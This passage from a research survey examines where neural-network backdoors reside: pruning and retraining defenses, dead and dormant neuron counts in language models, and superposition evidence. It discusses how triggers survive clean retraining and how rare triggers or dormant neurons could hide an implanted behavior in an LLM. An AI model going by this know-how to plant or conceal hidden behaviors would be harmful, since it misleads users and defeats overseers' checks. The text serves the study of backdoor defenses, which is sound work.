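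This result matches what the spare-capacity account predicts, most clearly for faces. The neurons removed in the first phase also show that the networks had more idle neurons than the backdoors used, but not that the networks kept these neurons in reserve.

### The same backdoors without idle neurons

Liu and colleagues then trained versions of the three networks in which clean and backdoored behavior shared neurons. In the sign network, they confined both to about 3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, which is about eight channels by the count Gu and colleagues list for their sign network. In the speech network, they confined both to about 15%. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs.

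Clean accuracy was slightly lower than in the ordinary backdoored networks: 97.4% versus 97.8% for faces, 98.8% versus 99.0% for speech, and 82.0% versus 84.9% for signs. The drop on signs may not be due to a lack of capacity, since after retraining on clean data the shared network reached 87.2%, slightly above the 85.7% that the ordinary backdoored network reached after the same retraining. But retraining also more than halved the backdoor's success rate, so it may have freed some capacity.

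Pruning the least active neurons first no longer worked. By the time it disabled the face backdoor, clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to the same 13% as before now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The earlier backdoors had used idle neurons but could have worked without them.

The strongest form of the spare-capacity account therefore fails even on the type of network that gave rise to it. However, the result is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because two behaviors can use the same eight channels even if the layer represents no more than eight features. Showing superposition would require counting the layer's features.

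### Can retraining on clean data reach the backdoor?

The spare-capacity account predicts that retraining on clean data leaves the backdoor alone, because silent neurons get no updates. For a ReLU neuron with output a, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input weights w is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a)·x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

When the neuron's activation a is zero, its output weights also get no gradient, because their gradients are proportional to a. Liu and colleagues used this argument to explain why retraining often fails to remove backdoors, and why pruning dormant neurons before retraining works better. The argument also implies that retraining should erase a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate.

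Their own results only partly fit this argument. The table shows attack success before any defense, after retraining alone, and after pruning followed by retraining, which they call fine-pruning. In the "ordinary" networks, the backdoor could use idle neurons, while in the "shared" networks it used the same neurons as clean inputs.

| Network | Type | No defense | Retraining alone | Fine-pruning |
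|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Only the sign networks behaved as the argument predicts. Retraining barely weakened the backdoor in the ordinary network and removed more than half of it in the shared one. The face backdoor disappeared completely in both networks, even though pruning had shown that the backdoor in the ordinary network depended on neurons with little activity on clean inputs. On speech, more of the backdoor survived in the shared network. This 8.5-point difference may be chance, since the table gives no spread across training runs, but the argument predicts a large difference in the other direction.

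The speech result for fine-pruning is also odd. Liu and colleagues say that in the shared networks, pruning removes only neurons that the backdoor doesn't use. Yet pruning before retraining lowered the backdoor's success rate from 52% to 0%, so it probably also removed some neurons that the backdoor used.

The gradient calculation is correct, but it covers only a silent neuron's own weights. Retraining can change earlier layers so that the trigger no longer activates the neuron, or strengthen other neurons until they outweigh it. A neuron with a low average activation may also fire on a few clean images, so its weights get updated. Any of these could explain the face result.

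Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured the gradients directly in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They used an 18-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). A faint image blended into the whole picture triggered the network's backdoor. Retraining for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their activations, and compared the neurons' gradients on a batch of 256 clean images at the start of retraining.

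The gradients were very small for all neurons, and not noticeably smaller for those most closely tied to the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survived because the network already fitted the clean data well, so retraining changed the network very little. If so, a backdoor can survive retraining in busy neurons as well as idle ones. They looked at gradients for only one attack in one layer, but gradients are more direct evidence than attack success after retraining.

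Across ten attacks on the same kind of network, retraining alone lowered the average attack success rate from 95.7% to 38.8%, and fine-pruning lowered it to 21.7%. Retraining alone nearly eliminated three backdoors but left two with success rates above 90%. Fine-pruning did much worse than retraining alone on two attacks, with success rates of 79% instead of 11% on one and 68% instead of 36% on the other.

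Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, had found the opposite order in tests of six attacks with only 500 clean images. Retraining alone lowered the attack success rate by an average of 85 percentage points, compared with 76 for fine-pruning. With a blended trigger, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time after fine-pruning and 47% after retraining alone. Whether removing inactive neurons helps depends on the attack, and probably also on the amount of clean data and the learning rate.

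### Are backdoor neurons the inactive ones?

Later defenses often remove backdoors by pruning, but most no longer choose neurons by their inactivity. Wu and Wang prune the neurons that are most sensitive to changes in their own weights and bias. To find them, they adjust every neuron's weights and bias by small percentages to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored network, most of these errors are the planted answer, even without a trigger.

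In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with 4,810 neurons by this count, pruning 233 neurons (about 5%) reduced the blended trigger's attack success from 100% to 0.46% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%. In a small digit classifier, pruning two neurons in the second layer disabled the backdoor, but pruning 150 in a later layer slightly increased attack success and damaged clean accuracy.

Wu and Wang explain the sensitivity by assuming that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, so a small perturbation activates them. Their method works whether or not this is true. They also tried pruning the neurons that contributed least to clean accuracy. This removed the backdoor at about the same point but lowered clean accuracy, because backdoor neurons and useful neurons were mixed in the ranking.

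A backdoor that disappears with a few neurons must be concentrated in those neurons, but they need not have been idle. Several measurements suggest that backdoor neurons are often quite active:

- Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, compared average activations in the last convolutional layer of a clean and a backdoored network. The highest was 0.57 in the clean network and 1.71 in the backdoored one. The neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger tended to respond to clean images as well.
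- *UNIT* (2024) compares the responses of selected backdoor neurons to 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in a ResNet-18. The responses to triggered images were much stronger.
- Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed one filter at a time and measured the loss on clean and triggered images. For some filters, both losses rose, so these filters served both tasks.

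Lin and colleagues also tried to destroy the networks' ordinary abilities by training them to make mistakes on clean images. The neurons whose weights changed most were largely the same ones that changed most when the researchers erased the backdoor using triggered images. This suggests that clean images activated the backdoor neurons, since training on clean images would hardly have changed neurons that stayed inactive.

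Li and colleagues found filters that serve both the backdoor and the clean task, but a filter contains many weights, so this doesn't prove that any single weight serves both. They assume that some of a filter's weights serve the backdoor and others the clean task, which would let the two tasks share a filter without sharing weights.

Backdoor neurons also tend to have large weights. Zhu and colleagues observed this in their networks and suggest that large weights let the trigger override an image's ordinary features. Li and colleagues found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that were equally important to ordinary accuracy. But some newer attacks produce small-weight backdoor filters, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing.

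*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) describes a defense that uses only the network's weights, without measuring activity. It calculates an upper limit on how fast each channel's output can change as the input changes, and prunes the channels with the highest limits. This makes sense because a trigger is often a small change to an image that has to cause a large change in the output. The method achieved the best removal results at the time, even though competing defenses had clean training data.

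Neurons can also change roles. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports an experiment that used training to weaken a backdoored ResNet-18's ordinary features and then restored them. During the recovery, neurons that had served the backdoor began to support ordinary classification.

Outside image recognition, pruning by inactivity has failed completely in at least one case. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) reports tests on a network that detects attacks in internet traffic. Removing the least active neurons from the first layer, the last layer or all layers left the backdoor in place, and heavy pruning reduced normal accuracy. Most neurons' activity correlated partly with the trigger's presence, which suggests that they served both normal detection and the backdoor.

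### How much of the network a backdoor needs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, pruned individual weights instead of neurons. They trained a network on data that included triggered images, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained it. With more than 99.97% of the weights gone, the network did little better than chance on clean images, but its backdoor still worked. The experiment doesn't show where the backdoor was in the full network, because each round of retraining could have moved it.

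Network size affects how well pruning can remove a backdoor without harming ordinary behavior. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, applied Wu and Wang's method to ResNet-18 and to a small network with six convolutional layers. In the small network, hardly any pruning threshold removed the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. They attribute this to removing whole channels, which also discards information that the clean task needs, and propose weakening individual weights instead.

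This is consistent with smaller networks sharing more of their neurons between tasks. But the two networks also differed in design, and Chai and Chen illustrate the problem using only one attack. Wu and Wang had pruned a backdoor from MobileNet-V2, a compact network, although its clean accuracy dropped sharply once they removed more than 5% of its neurons.

### Why these networks are an easy case

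The 2018 experiments used only ReLU convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues caution that their defense may not carry over to other architectures. They also pruned only one layer in each network. A backdoor that depends on idle neurons in one layer may still share neurons in the other layers, and the sign network seems to have built up its trigger detector over several layers.

The tasks were also easy for networks of this size. The sign network had to distinguish three categories, and 3% of one layer's neurons could handle both them and the backdoor. The superposition account also predicts that a backdoor will hardly reduce clean accuracy in a network with this much unused capacity, so good clean accuracy does not favor either account. A language model has to predict text on almost any subject and may have much less unused capacity.

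The triggers were also common in training. Liu and colleagues added a triggered copy of every training image to the sign data, so half of the images had the trigger. In the speech data, about one sample in eleven had it. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, common and important features each got their own dimension, while rarer ones shared dimensions. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are therefore consistent with the superposition account when half of the training images contain it. A trigger that appears in one document in a million would be a much better test of whether rare behaviors get their own neurons.

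## Measurements of idle neurons in language models

Liu and colleagues could remove more than two thirds of a layer's neurons in the image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. Most counts of idle neurons in recent language models are far lower, though a similar share would make the spare-capacity account plausible for them too. The counts depend heavily on the activation function and on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

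The counts also measure different things. Besides dead and dormant neurons, there are rarely active neurons, which fire on few tokens but are useful on those tokens, and redundant neurons, which may fire all the time but closely follow another neuron's activity. A neuron that responds only to the word "formaldehyde" is rarely active, but it would look dead if the model were tested on film reviews.

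### Silent layers in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it never fired on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, forum posts, code, legal texts and medical abstracts.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had a higher share of dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

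Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers mostly process words and short phrases, and that a large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns their own neuron. The live neurons in the early layers support this. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that fired almost exclusively on one to five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, which would explain why none stay idle there. If so, the spare-capacity account could hold in the early layers of OPT and the superposition account in the later ones.

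Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. A neuron that fires on one token in a million would almost certainly have fired in 20 million tokens. But suppose a trigger occurs in one document in a million, documents average 1,000 tokens, and a neuron fires once per trigger. The trigger then has only about a 2% chance of appearing in 20 million tokens. A neuron that detects it would almost always be counted as dead, so we can't tell from a count of dead neurons whether that space is empty or already holds a hidden behavior.

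### Models with smoother activation functions

Most current models don't use the plain ReLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted design of its type and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights, called the gate weights g and the up weights u, and its activation is

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

For large positive z, the SiLU is close to z. As z decreases from zero, the SiLU dips slightly below zero and then approaches zero without reaching it. Some recent work still uses a form of ReLU, however. *Training nGPT* (2026) uses the Nemotron-3 architecture, which has a squared ReLU.

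Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared models with different activation functions. For smooth functions, they called a neuron dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data, which consisted of questions, online comments, film reviews and tests of common sense. For ReLU, the activation had to be exactly zero. To save computation, they examined only the first, middle and last blocks of each model.

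| Model | Activation function | Dead in first block | Dead in middle block | Dead in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Singh and Sajjad hypothesize that the SiLU explains the low counts in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. This is plausible because the SiLU passes some gradient back even when its input is negative, so training can still change a neuron that has fallen nearly silent. But Phi-2 uses the GELU, which is also smooth, and it has almost as many dead neurons in its first block as OPT.

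Some of the difference between Phi-2 and the SiLU models may come from the threshold. As the input becomes more negative, the GELU approaches zero faster than the SiLU, so its output enters the ±0.1 band at an input of about −1.5, compared with about −3.5 for the SiLU. A neuron whose input was −2.5 on every token would count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama, although its output would not vary between tokens in either model.

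Singh and Sajjad also recorded activations directly after the activation function. In a SwiGLU layer, the model then multiplies each recorded value by u·x, which may be close to zero. The near-zero counts therefore show that the gate values of these neurons vary, but not that every neuron contributes to the layer's output.

### Dead neurons in models trained with Muon

Dewulf, Pai and colleagues found in *Aurora* (2026) that neurons can die even with a smooth activation function. They studied Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan published in 2024, after Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 had come out. Developers now use Muon for models up to frontier scale.

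Dewulf and colleagues used a criterion that combines activity with learning. They ran each model on text for a thousand steps without changing its weights, and calculated each neuron's leverage score, the squared length of the update Muon would have given it. They counted a neuron as dead if its leverage was below 1% of the layer's average for both the gate and the up weights, and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median. They chose these thresholds because they correctly picked out the dead neurons in models the team had trained itself.

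In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Essential AI, about 1.1% of neurons (5,633 of 524,288) were dead on educational web text. Most were in the early layers, and beyond layer ten, less than 0.1% of each layer's neurons were dead. The counts on code, mathematics and a second collection of web text differed by at most seven neurons, and 99.8% of the dead neurons were the same in all four cases. Specialization in code or mathematics therefore does not explain why these neurons are inactive on ordinary prose.

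Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers consist of many small MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The first layer is an ordinary MLP with 8,192 neurons, of which 2,341 (28.6%) were dead on the same web text. The experts did not have this problem.

Dewulf and colleagues call these counts preliminary. They had no record of how the two models' neurons had developed, so they could not always distinguish a dead neuron from a useful one that training had finished adjusting. Some neurons in the later layers of Rnj-1 had very low leverage but were strongly active, and a criterion based on updates alone would have miscounted them.

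### How Muon leaves neurons behind

Muon treats a layer's input weights as a matrix with one row per neuron. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M of the same shape and writes M as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length one and Σ contains the strength of each direction. It then sets all the strengths to 1 and changes the weights in proportion to UVᵀ. Directions with a weak gradient therefore get steps as large as those with a strong one.

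This makes the update equally large in every direction, but not necessarily for every neuron. Suppose three neurons each have two inputs, and their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). If these gradients are the rows of a matrix, its two columns are at right angles, so Muon only has to scale each column to length one. Both columns are already almost this length, so the third neuron's update stays about a hundred times smaller than the others.

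If two neurons instead have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), Muon scales the second gradient up to length 1, so the weak neuron gets a full-sized update. In general, exact Muon updates have the same length for every neuron when a layer has no more neurons than inputs, but not when it has more. Ordinary MLP layers usually have several times more neurons than inputs. The experts in Laguna-XS.2 have fewer, which explains why their neurons stayed alive.

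A neuron with a weak gradient can get stuck because it receives small updates, so it learns little and contributes little to the output. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that its output weights then also get a weak gradient, which would keep the neuron from becoming useful. In their training runs, neurons separated early into a group with near-average leverage and a group with almost none, and the neurons with the lowest leverage never recovered. They saw the same pattern with SwiGLU and squared ReLU, so the choice of activation function does not explain it.

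### By-product or reserve?

Dewulf and colleagues then changed the optimizer to keep neurons alive. Their first method, U-NorMuon, scales every neuron's update in these layers to the same length. It eliminated the dead neurons in all their experiments and lowered the validation loss of a model with 340 million parameters from 2.591 to 2.561. A second method, Aurora, also equalizes the updates but distorts Muon's directions less. It had a lower loss than Muon at 340 million and at 1.1 billion parameters. Its advantage grew as they widened the MLP layers, which would be expected if Muon leaves more neurons unused in wider layers.

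The benchmark results are less clear. At 1.1 billion parameters, the average score was 56.0 with Muon, 55.5 with U-NorMuon and 57.2 with Aurora. Nearly all of Aurora's lead over Muon came from one of the eight tests, MMLU, which consists of exam questions on many subjects. Aurora scored 38.8 on it and Muon scored 29.7. Equalizing the updates also changes how live neurons learn, so the revived neurons may account for only part of the lower loss.

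In another study, reviving dead neurons made almost no difference. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) wanted few neurons to fire on each token, because such models can run faster. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with gated layers of 5,632 neurons and ReLU activations, and added a penalty on total activation to the loss. They counted a neuron as dead if it did not fire during a whole training step of about a million tokens. With their recommended penalty, more than 30% of the neurons died, most of them within the first billion tokens of training. Average accuracy on seven tests fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%, and the loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297.

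Cetin and colleagues then repeated the training, but after every step they moved the gate weights of dead neurons partway back toward random starting values. Almost no dead neurons remained. Across the model's 28 layers, this kept roughly 47,000 neurons in use that would otherwise have died. The loss was 2.298, practically the same as before, and accuracy was 46.6%. The penalty probably limited how much these neurons could help, since the average number active on each token was 29 with or without them.

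In both studies, the idleness looks like a by-product of training rather than a reserve of neurons kept free for later use. With Muon, it came from the way the optimizer divided its updates, and in the other study it came from an explicit penalty on activity. When the researchers counteracted these causes, the idle neurons almost entirely disappeared, and the models performed about as well or better. If training favored a reserve, some idle neurons should have survived these changes, at least in the runs without a penalty on activity.

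A backdoor could still use neurons that are idle by accident. Only 1.1% of Rnj-1's neurons are idle, but those 5,633 neurons may be more than enough to detect a single phrase. In the strongest form of the spare-capacity account, however, idle neurons also produce the response. The dead neurons in OPT and Rnj-1 are mostly in early layers, so the later steps of a complicated behavior would have to use neurons that are already active.

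Training may also have trouble using idle neurons. A dead ReLU neuron gets no updates from doctored examples either, unless the trigger or changes in earlier layers activate it. A neuron that has received very small updates under Muon would keep receiving them if the developer continued training with Muon, unless the doctored examples gave it a much stronger gradient. A different optimizer might use it more easily. The number of dead neurons is therefore only a rough estimate of the spare capacity that training can use.

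### Rarely active neurons

A neuron can be silent on nearly every token without being idle in the sense used in the spare-capacity account. Without any penalty, Cetin and colleagues found that an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer fired on a given token, or about 16%. With the penalty, the average fell to 29, or 0.5%, but the number varied greatly between tokens. In many layers, at least one token activated more than ten times the average number of neurons. Few neurons fired on fragments of web addresses, where the next token is easy to predict, while many more fired on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde".

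If 29 neurons fire on a token, the other 5,603 are inactive on that token, but most of them are needed for other tokens. More than 30% of the model's neurons were dead and 99.5% were inactive on a typical token, so about two thirds of each layer was inactive on that token but used on others. Treating the full 99.5% as spare capacity would overestimate it by a factor of about three.

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the set of apparently idle neurons shrinks as the number of inputs grows. They asked the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B factual questions in ten languages. For each question, they listed the neurons whose activation at the last token was zero or negative in all ten languages. These were the most common kind of neuron overall, but fewer than 10% of them stayed inactive across all the questions. When they looked at every token of a question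 instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout. They therefore advise caution in pruning, since removing neurons that look inactive may damage the model.

These percentages use a looser definition of inactivity than Voita and colleagues did. The definition counts neurons with slightly negative activations as inactive, even though they still affect the output a little.

### Dormant neurons in the last layer

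Researchers can also suppress neurons and measure how much the model's predictions change. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this in the last MLP layer of several recent models. They call a set of neurons dormant if zeroing the neurons' gates changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs very little on average. Neurons in a dormant set may still be active, as long as their activity has little effect on the predictions.

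To measure the change, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If P(t) is the probability of token t before the change and Q(t) the probability afterwards, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t)).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the change makes these 52% and 48%, the divergence is 0.0008.

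Zeng and colleagues selected 128 neurons with little influence and suppressed them together. On ordinary inputs not used for the selection, the mean divergence stayed below 0.001 in both Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Qwen3.6-27B. A standard inequality implies that less than about 2.3 percentage points of probability moved between tokens on average. The 128 neurons are about 1% of the more than 12,000 in the last MLP layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues also showed that such neurons can hold an implanted behavior.

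This finding is compatible with the near absence of dead neurons in the last blocks that Singh and Sajjad examined. A neuron can be active well outside the ±0.1 band and still make little difference, because its output weights are small or because other neurons push the same predictions more strongly. Singh and Sajjad found no dead neurons among the 11,008 in the last block of Llama-2-7B, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, only 16 had an estimated influence on the answer greater than 80% of the strongest neuron's. Individual contributions are therefore very unequal, though the remaining neurons may still matter together.

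The measurement by Zeng and colleagues is direct evidence that recent language models have neurons that could be repurposed for a hidden behavior with little effect on ordinary predictions. It does not show how many such neurons there are, because the researchers tested at most 256 at a time. It is also not evidence that ordinary training would use these neurons for a rare behavior, because the researchers selected them deliberately.

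A low average can also hide rare but important uses. Suppose suppressing the neurons changed nothing on 999 predictions out of 1,000, but on the other one cut the probability of a nearly certain token to 37%. The divergence on that prediction would be about 1, and the mean would be about 0.001. The inputs came largely from models doing tasks in a computer terminal, so the same neurons might matter more for poetry or medical advice.

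### Redundant neurons and weights

Singh and Sajjad also looked for redundant neurons by counting pairs whose activations had a correlation above 0.8 on the yes-or-no questions. Phi-2 had 907,352 such pairs and Llama-2-7B had only 21,644. A single layer of Llama-2-7B contains about 60 million pairs, so even if all the correlated pairs were in one layer, they would be less than 0.04% of its pairs.

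The number of pairs is a poor measure of how many neurons one could remove. A group of 1,348 neurons that all correlate with one another contains about 908,000 pairs, so Phi-2's total could come from fewer than 1,400 interchangeable neurons, or from many thousands with a few partners each. Correlation also ignores the size of activations, so two nearly silent neurons can count as redundant. Phi-2 has many dead neurons by the ±0.1 criterion, and some of its correlated pairs may consist of these.

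Singh and Sajjad cite Dalvi and colleagues (2020), who found that language models could keep 97% of their accuracy with only 10% of their neurons. Those were older models adapted to particular tasks. A model that only classifies film reviews needs much less of its knowledge than one that answers questions on any subject, so the 10% is not an estimate of how many neurons a general-purpose model needs.

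Quantization tests a different kind of redundancy by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits instead of 16, for example, a weight can take only 16 values instead of about 65,000. Every neuron remains, but the model loses the fine differences between weights. In most of Singh and Sajjad's tests, accuracy fell by only 1 to 4%, but Llama-2-7B lost 14% on recognizing toxic comments with 4-bit weights, and Phi-2 lost 17% on film reviews with 8-bit weights.

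Quantization hardly changed the share of dead neurons. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35% with 16-bit weights and 23.43% with 4-bit weights. The first blocks of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had at most 0.05% dead neurons at any precision, yet both models usually tolerated losing most of the bits in their weights. A model with almost no dead neurons can therefore have a lot of redundant precision. In principle, a hidden behavior could be stored in this precision through small changes to many weights of busy neurons. This would require no idle neurons, but coarse quantization might erase the behavior.

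### Does longer training use up the room?

Training for longer does not seem to bring dead neurons back into use. Dewulf and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, about 290 tokens per parameter for their smaller model and 90 for the larger one. Cetin and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Even with the longer training, neurons that were dead early in training with Muon were still dead at the end.

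Redundancy among live neurons may behave differently, because these neurons keep receiving updates. Further training could give two correlated neurons separate roles, or make the model rely more on small differences between weights. The longer a model trained, the more accuracy it would then lose from the same pruning or quantization. The comparison by Singh and Sajjad can't test this, since their models differ in size, data and design as well as training length. A direct test would prune and quantize the same model at several points during training. If the damage grew steadily while the number of dead neurons stayed constant, a behavior learned late in training would have to compete for weights the model already uses, even though idle neurons remained.

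## Measurements of shared neurons in language models

Few neurons are inactive in most recent language models, but a neuron can be active without being shared by several features. Superposition is the stronger claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and the evidence for it is indirect.

### Word pairs in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for more than 100 features in seven open Pythia models from EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's neuron activations whether the feature is present. The probe could use at most k neurons, with k between 1 and 256. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron tracks the feature.

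Sharing was clearest for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different when they appear separately. In the early layers, many single neurons fired on one of these compounds but not on other word pairs that contained one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

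A polysemantic neuron can't identify "social security" by itself, because some unrelated phrases activate it more strongly. But when Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three such neurons from one layer, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security" and up to 4 on other phrases. If an unrelated phrase activates only one of the three, its sum is at most 4, compared with 9 for "social security".

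Phrases suit this kind of sharing because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so these features never occur together. A backdoor's trigger phrase is the same type of feature, so an early layer could detect it with neurons that already respond to other phrases.

The weights also provide evidence of superposition. In an idealized model of how a layer could detect many phrases with few neurons, the neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases. Pythia's early layers have this pattern, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

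Some neurons in the middle layers seem to represent a single feature, such as French text. Another neuron fired on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model's predictions worse on the kind of text the neuron responds to and hardly affected other text. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

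This is almost the reverse of what Voita and colleagues found in OPT, where the early layers had dead neurons and neurons devoted to single words, while the later layers seemed crowded. Both findings may be correct, since one concerns single tokens and the other phrases, and the two model families use different activation functions. But they make it hard to say in general which layers have spare capacity.

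The word pairs are good evidence that neurons are shared, but weaker evidence that there are more features than neurons. A layer has far more than 21 neurons, so the second claim depends on how many other phrases the layer detects, and Gurnee and colleagues did not count them. They also did not show that later layers use the sum of the three neurons.

A probe may also need several neurons because a feature is a combination of simpler features. A model could recognize a living female soccer player from one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer", without any superposition. This explanation does not fit the word-pair neurons well, because the phrases that activate them are unrelated.

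### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has a full dimension for each. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the network can read either feature without interference.

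For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines superposition by feature directions instead of neuron responses. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all the features to a chosen accuracy.

Some computations also require neurons that respond to two features. A network can multiply x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. The neurons that compute the first square respond to both x and y, even though the layer represents only two features.

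The rotation objection is weaker for MLP layers because their activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons during training. An arbitrary rotation is therefore less likely in the layers that Gurnee and colleagues studied, but still possible. Lecomte and colleagues found that features can also share a neuron by chance. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

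Deciding what a neuron represents is also difficult. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who looked at the texts that most strongly activated various directions and found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate a layer's activations for each token as closely as possible, using a weighted sum of only a few directions from a long list. If the layer stores features in superposition, the learned directions should match those features.

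Researchers choose in advance how many directions a sparse autoencoder learns, so that number is not evidence for superposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 directions for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. Evidence has to come from tests of whether the directions are meaningful, and the researchers asked whether such tests can distinguish trained directions from nearly random ones.

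They trained ordinary autoencoders and several restricted versions. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move, but only to within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each direction stayed random. These are the paper's headline comparisons:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
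|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from the learned directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, a language model described what activated a direction and then used the description to guess which of 100 passages would activate it. Half of the passages activated it, so random guessing would score 0.5. A successful edit in the last test would, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

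The directions in the second version were not entirely random, because this version could still learn a great deal. A direction that has moved 37 degrees from its starting point can have an overlap of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Completely fixed directions did clearly worse on two of the tests, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. But they matched the fully trained autoencoder at predicting a concept from a single direction, where both scored 0.70 at one setting. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

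Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built to contain superposition, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features. When all features were equally frequent, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none.

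The autoencoders also failed where superposition was certain, so their failures are not evidence against it. The failures weaken the evidence for superposition from autoencoders, because a good score does not show that the directions an autoencoder finds are the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders.

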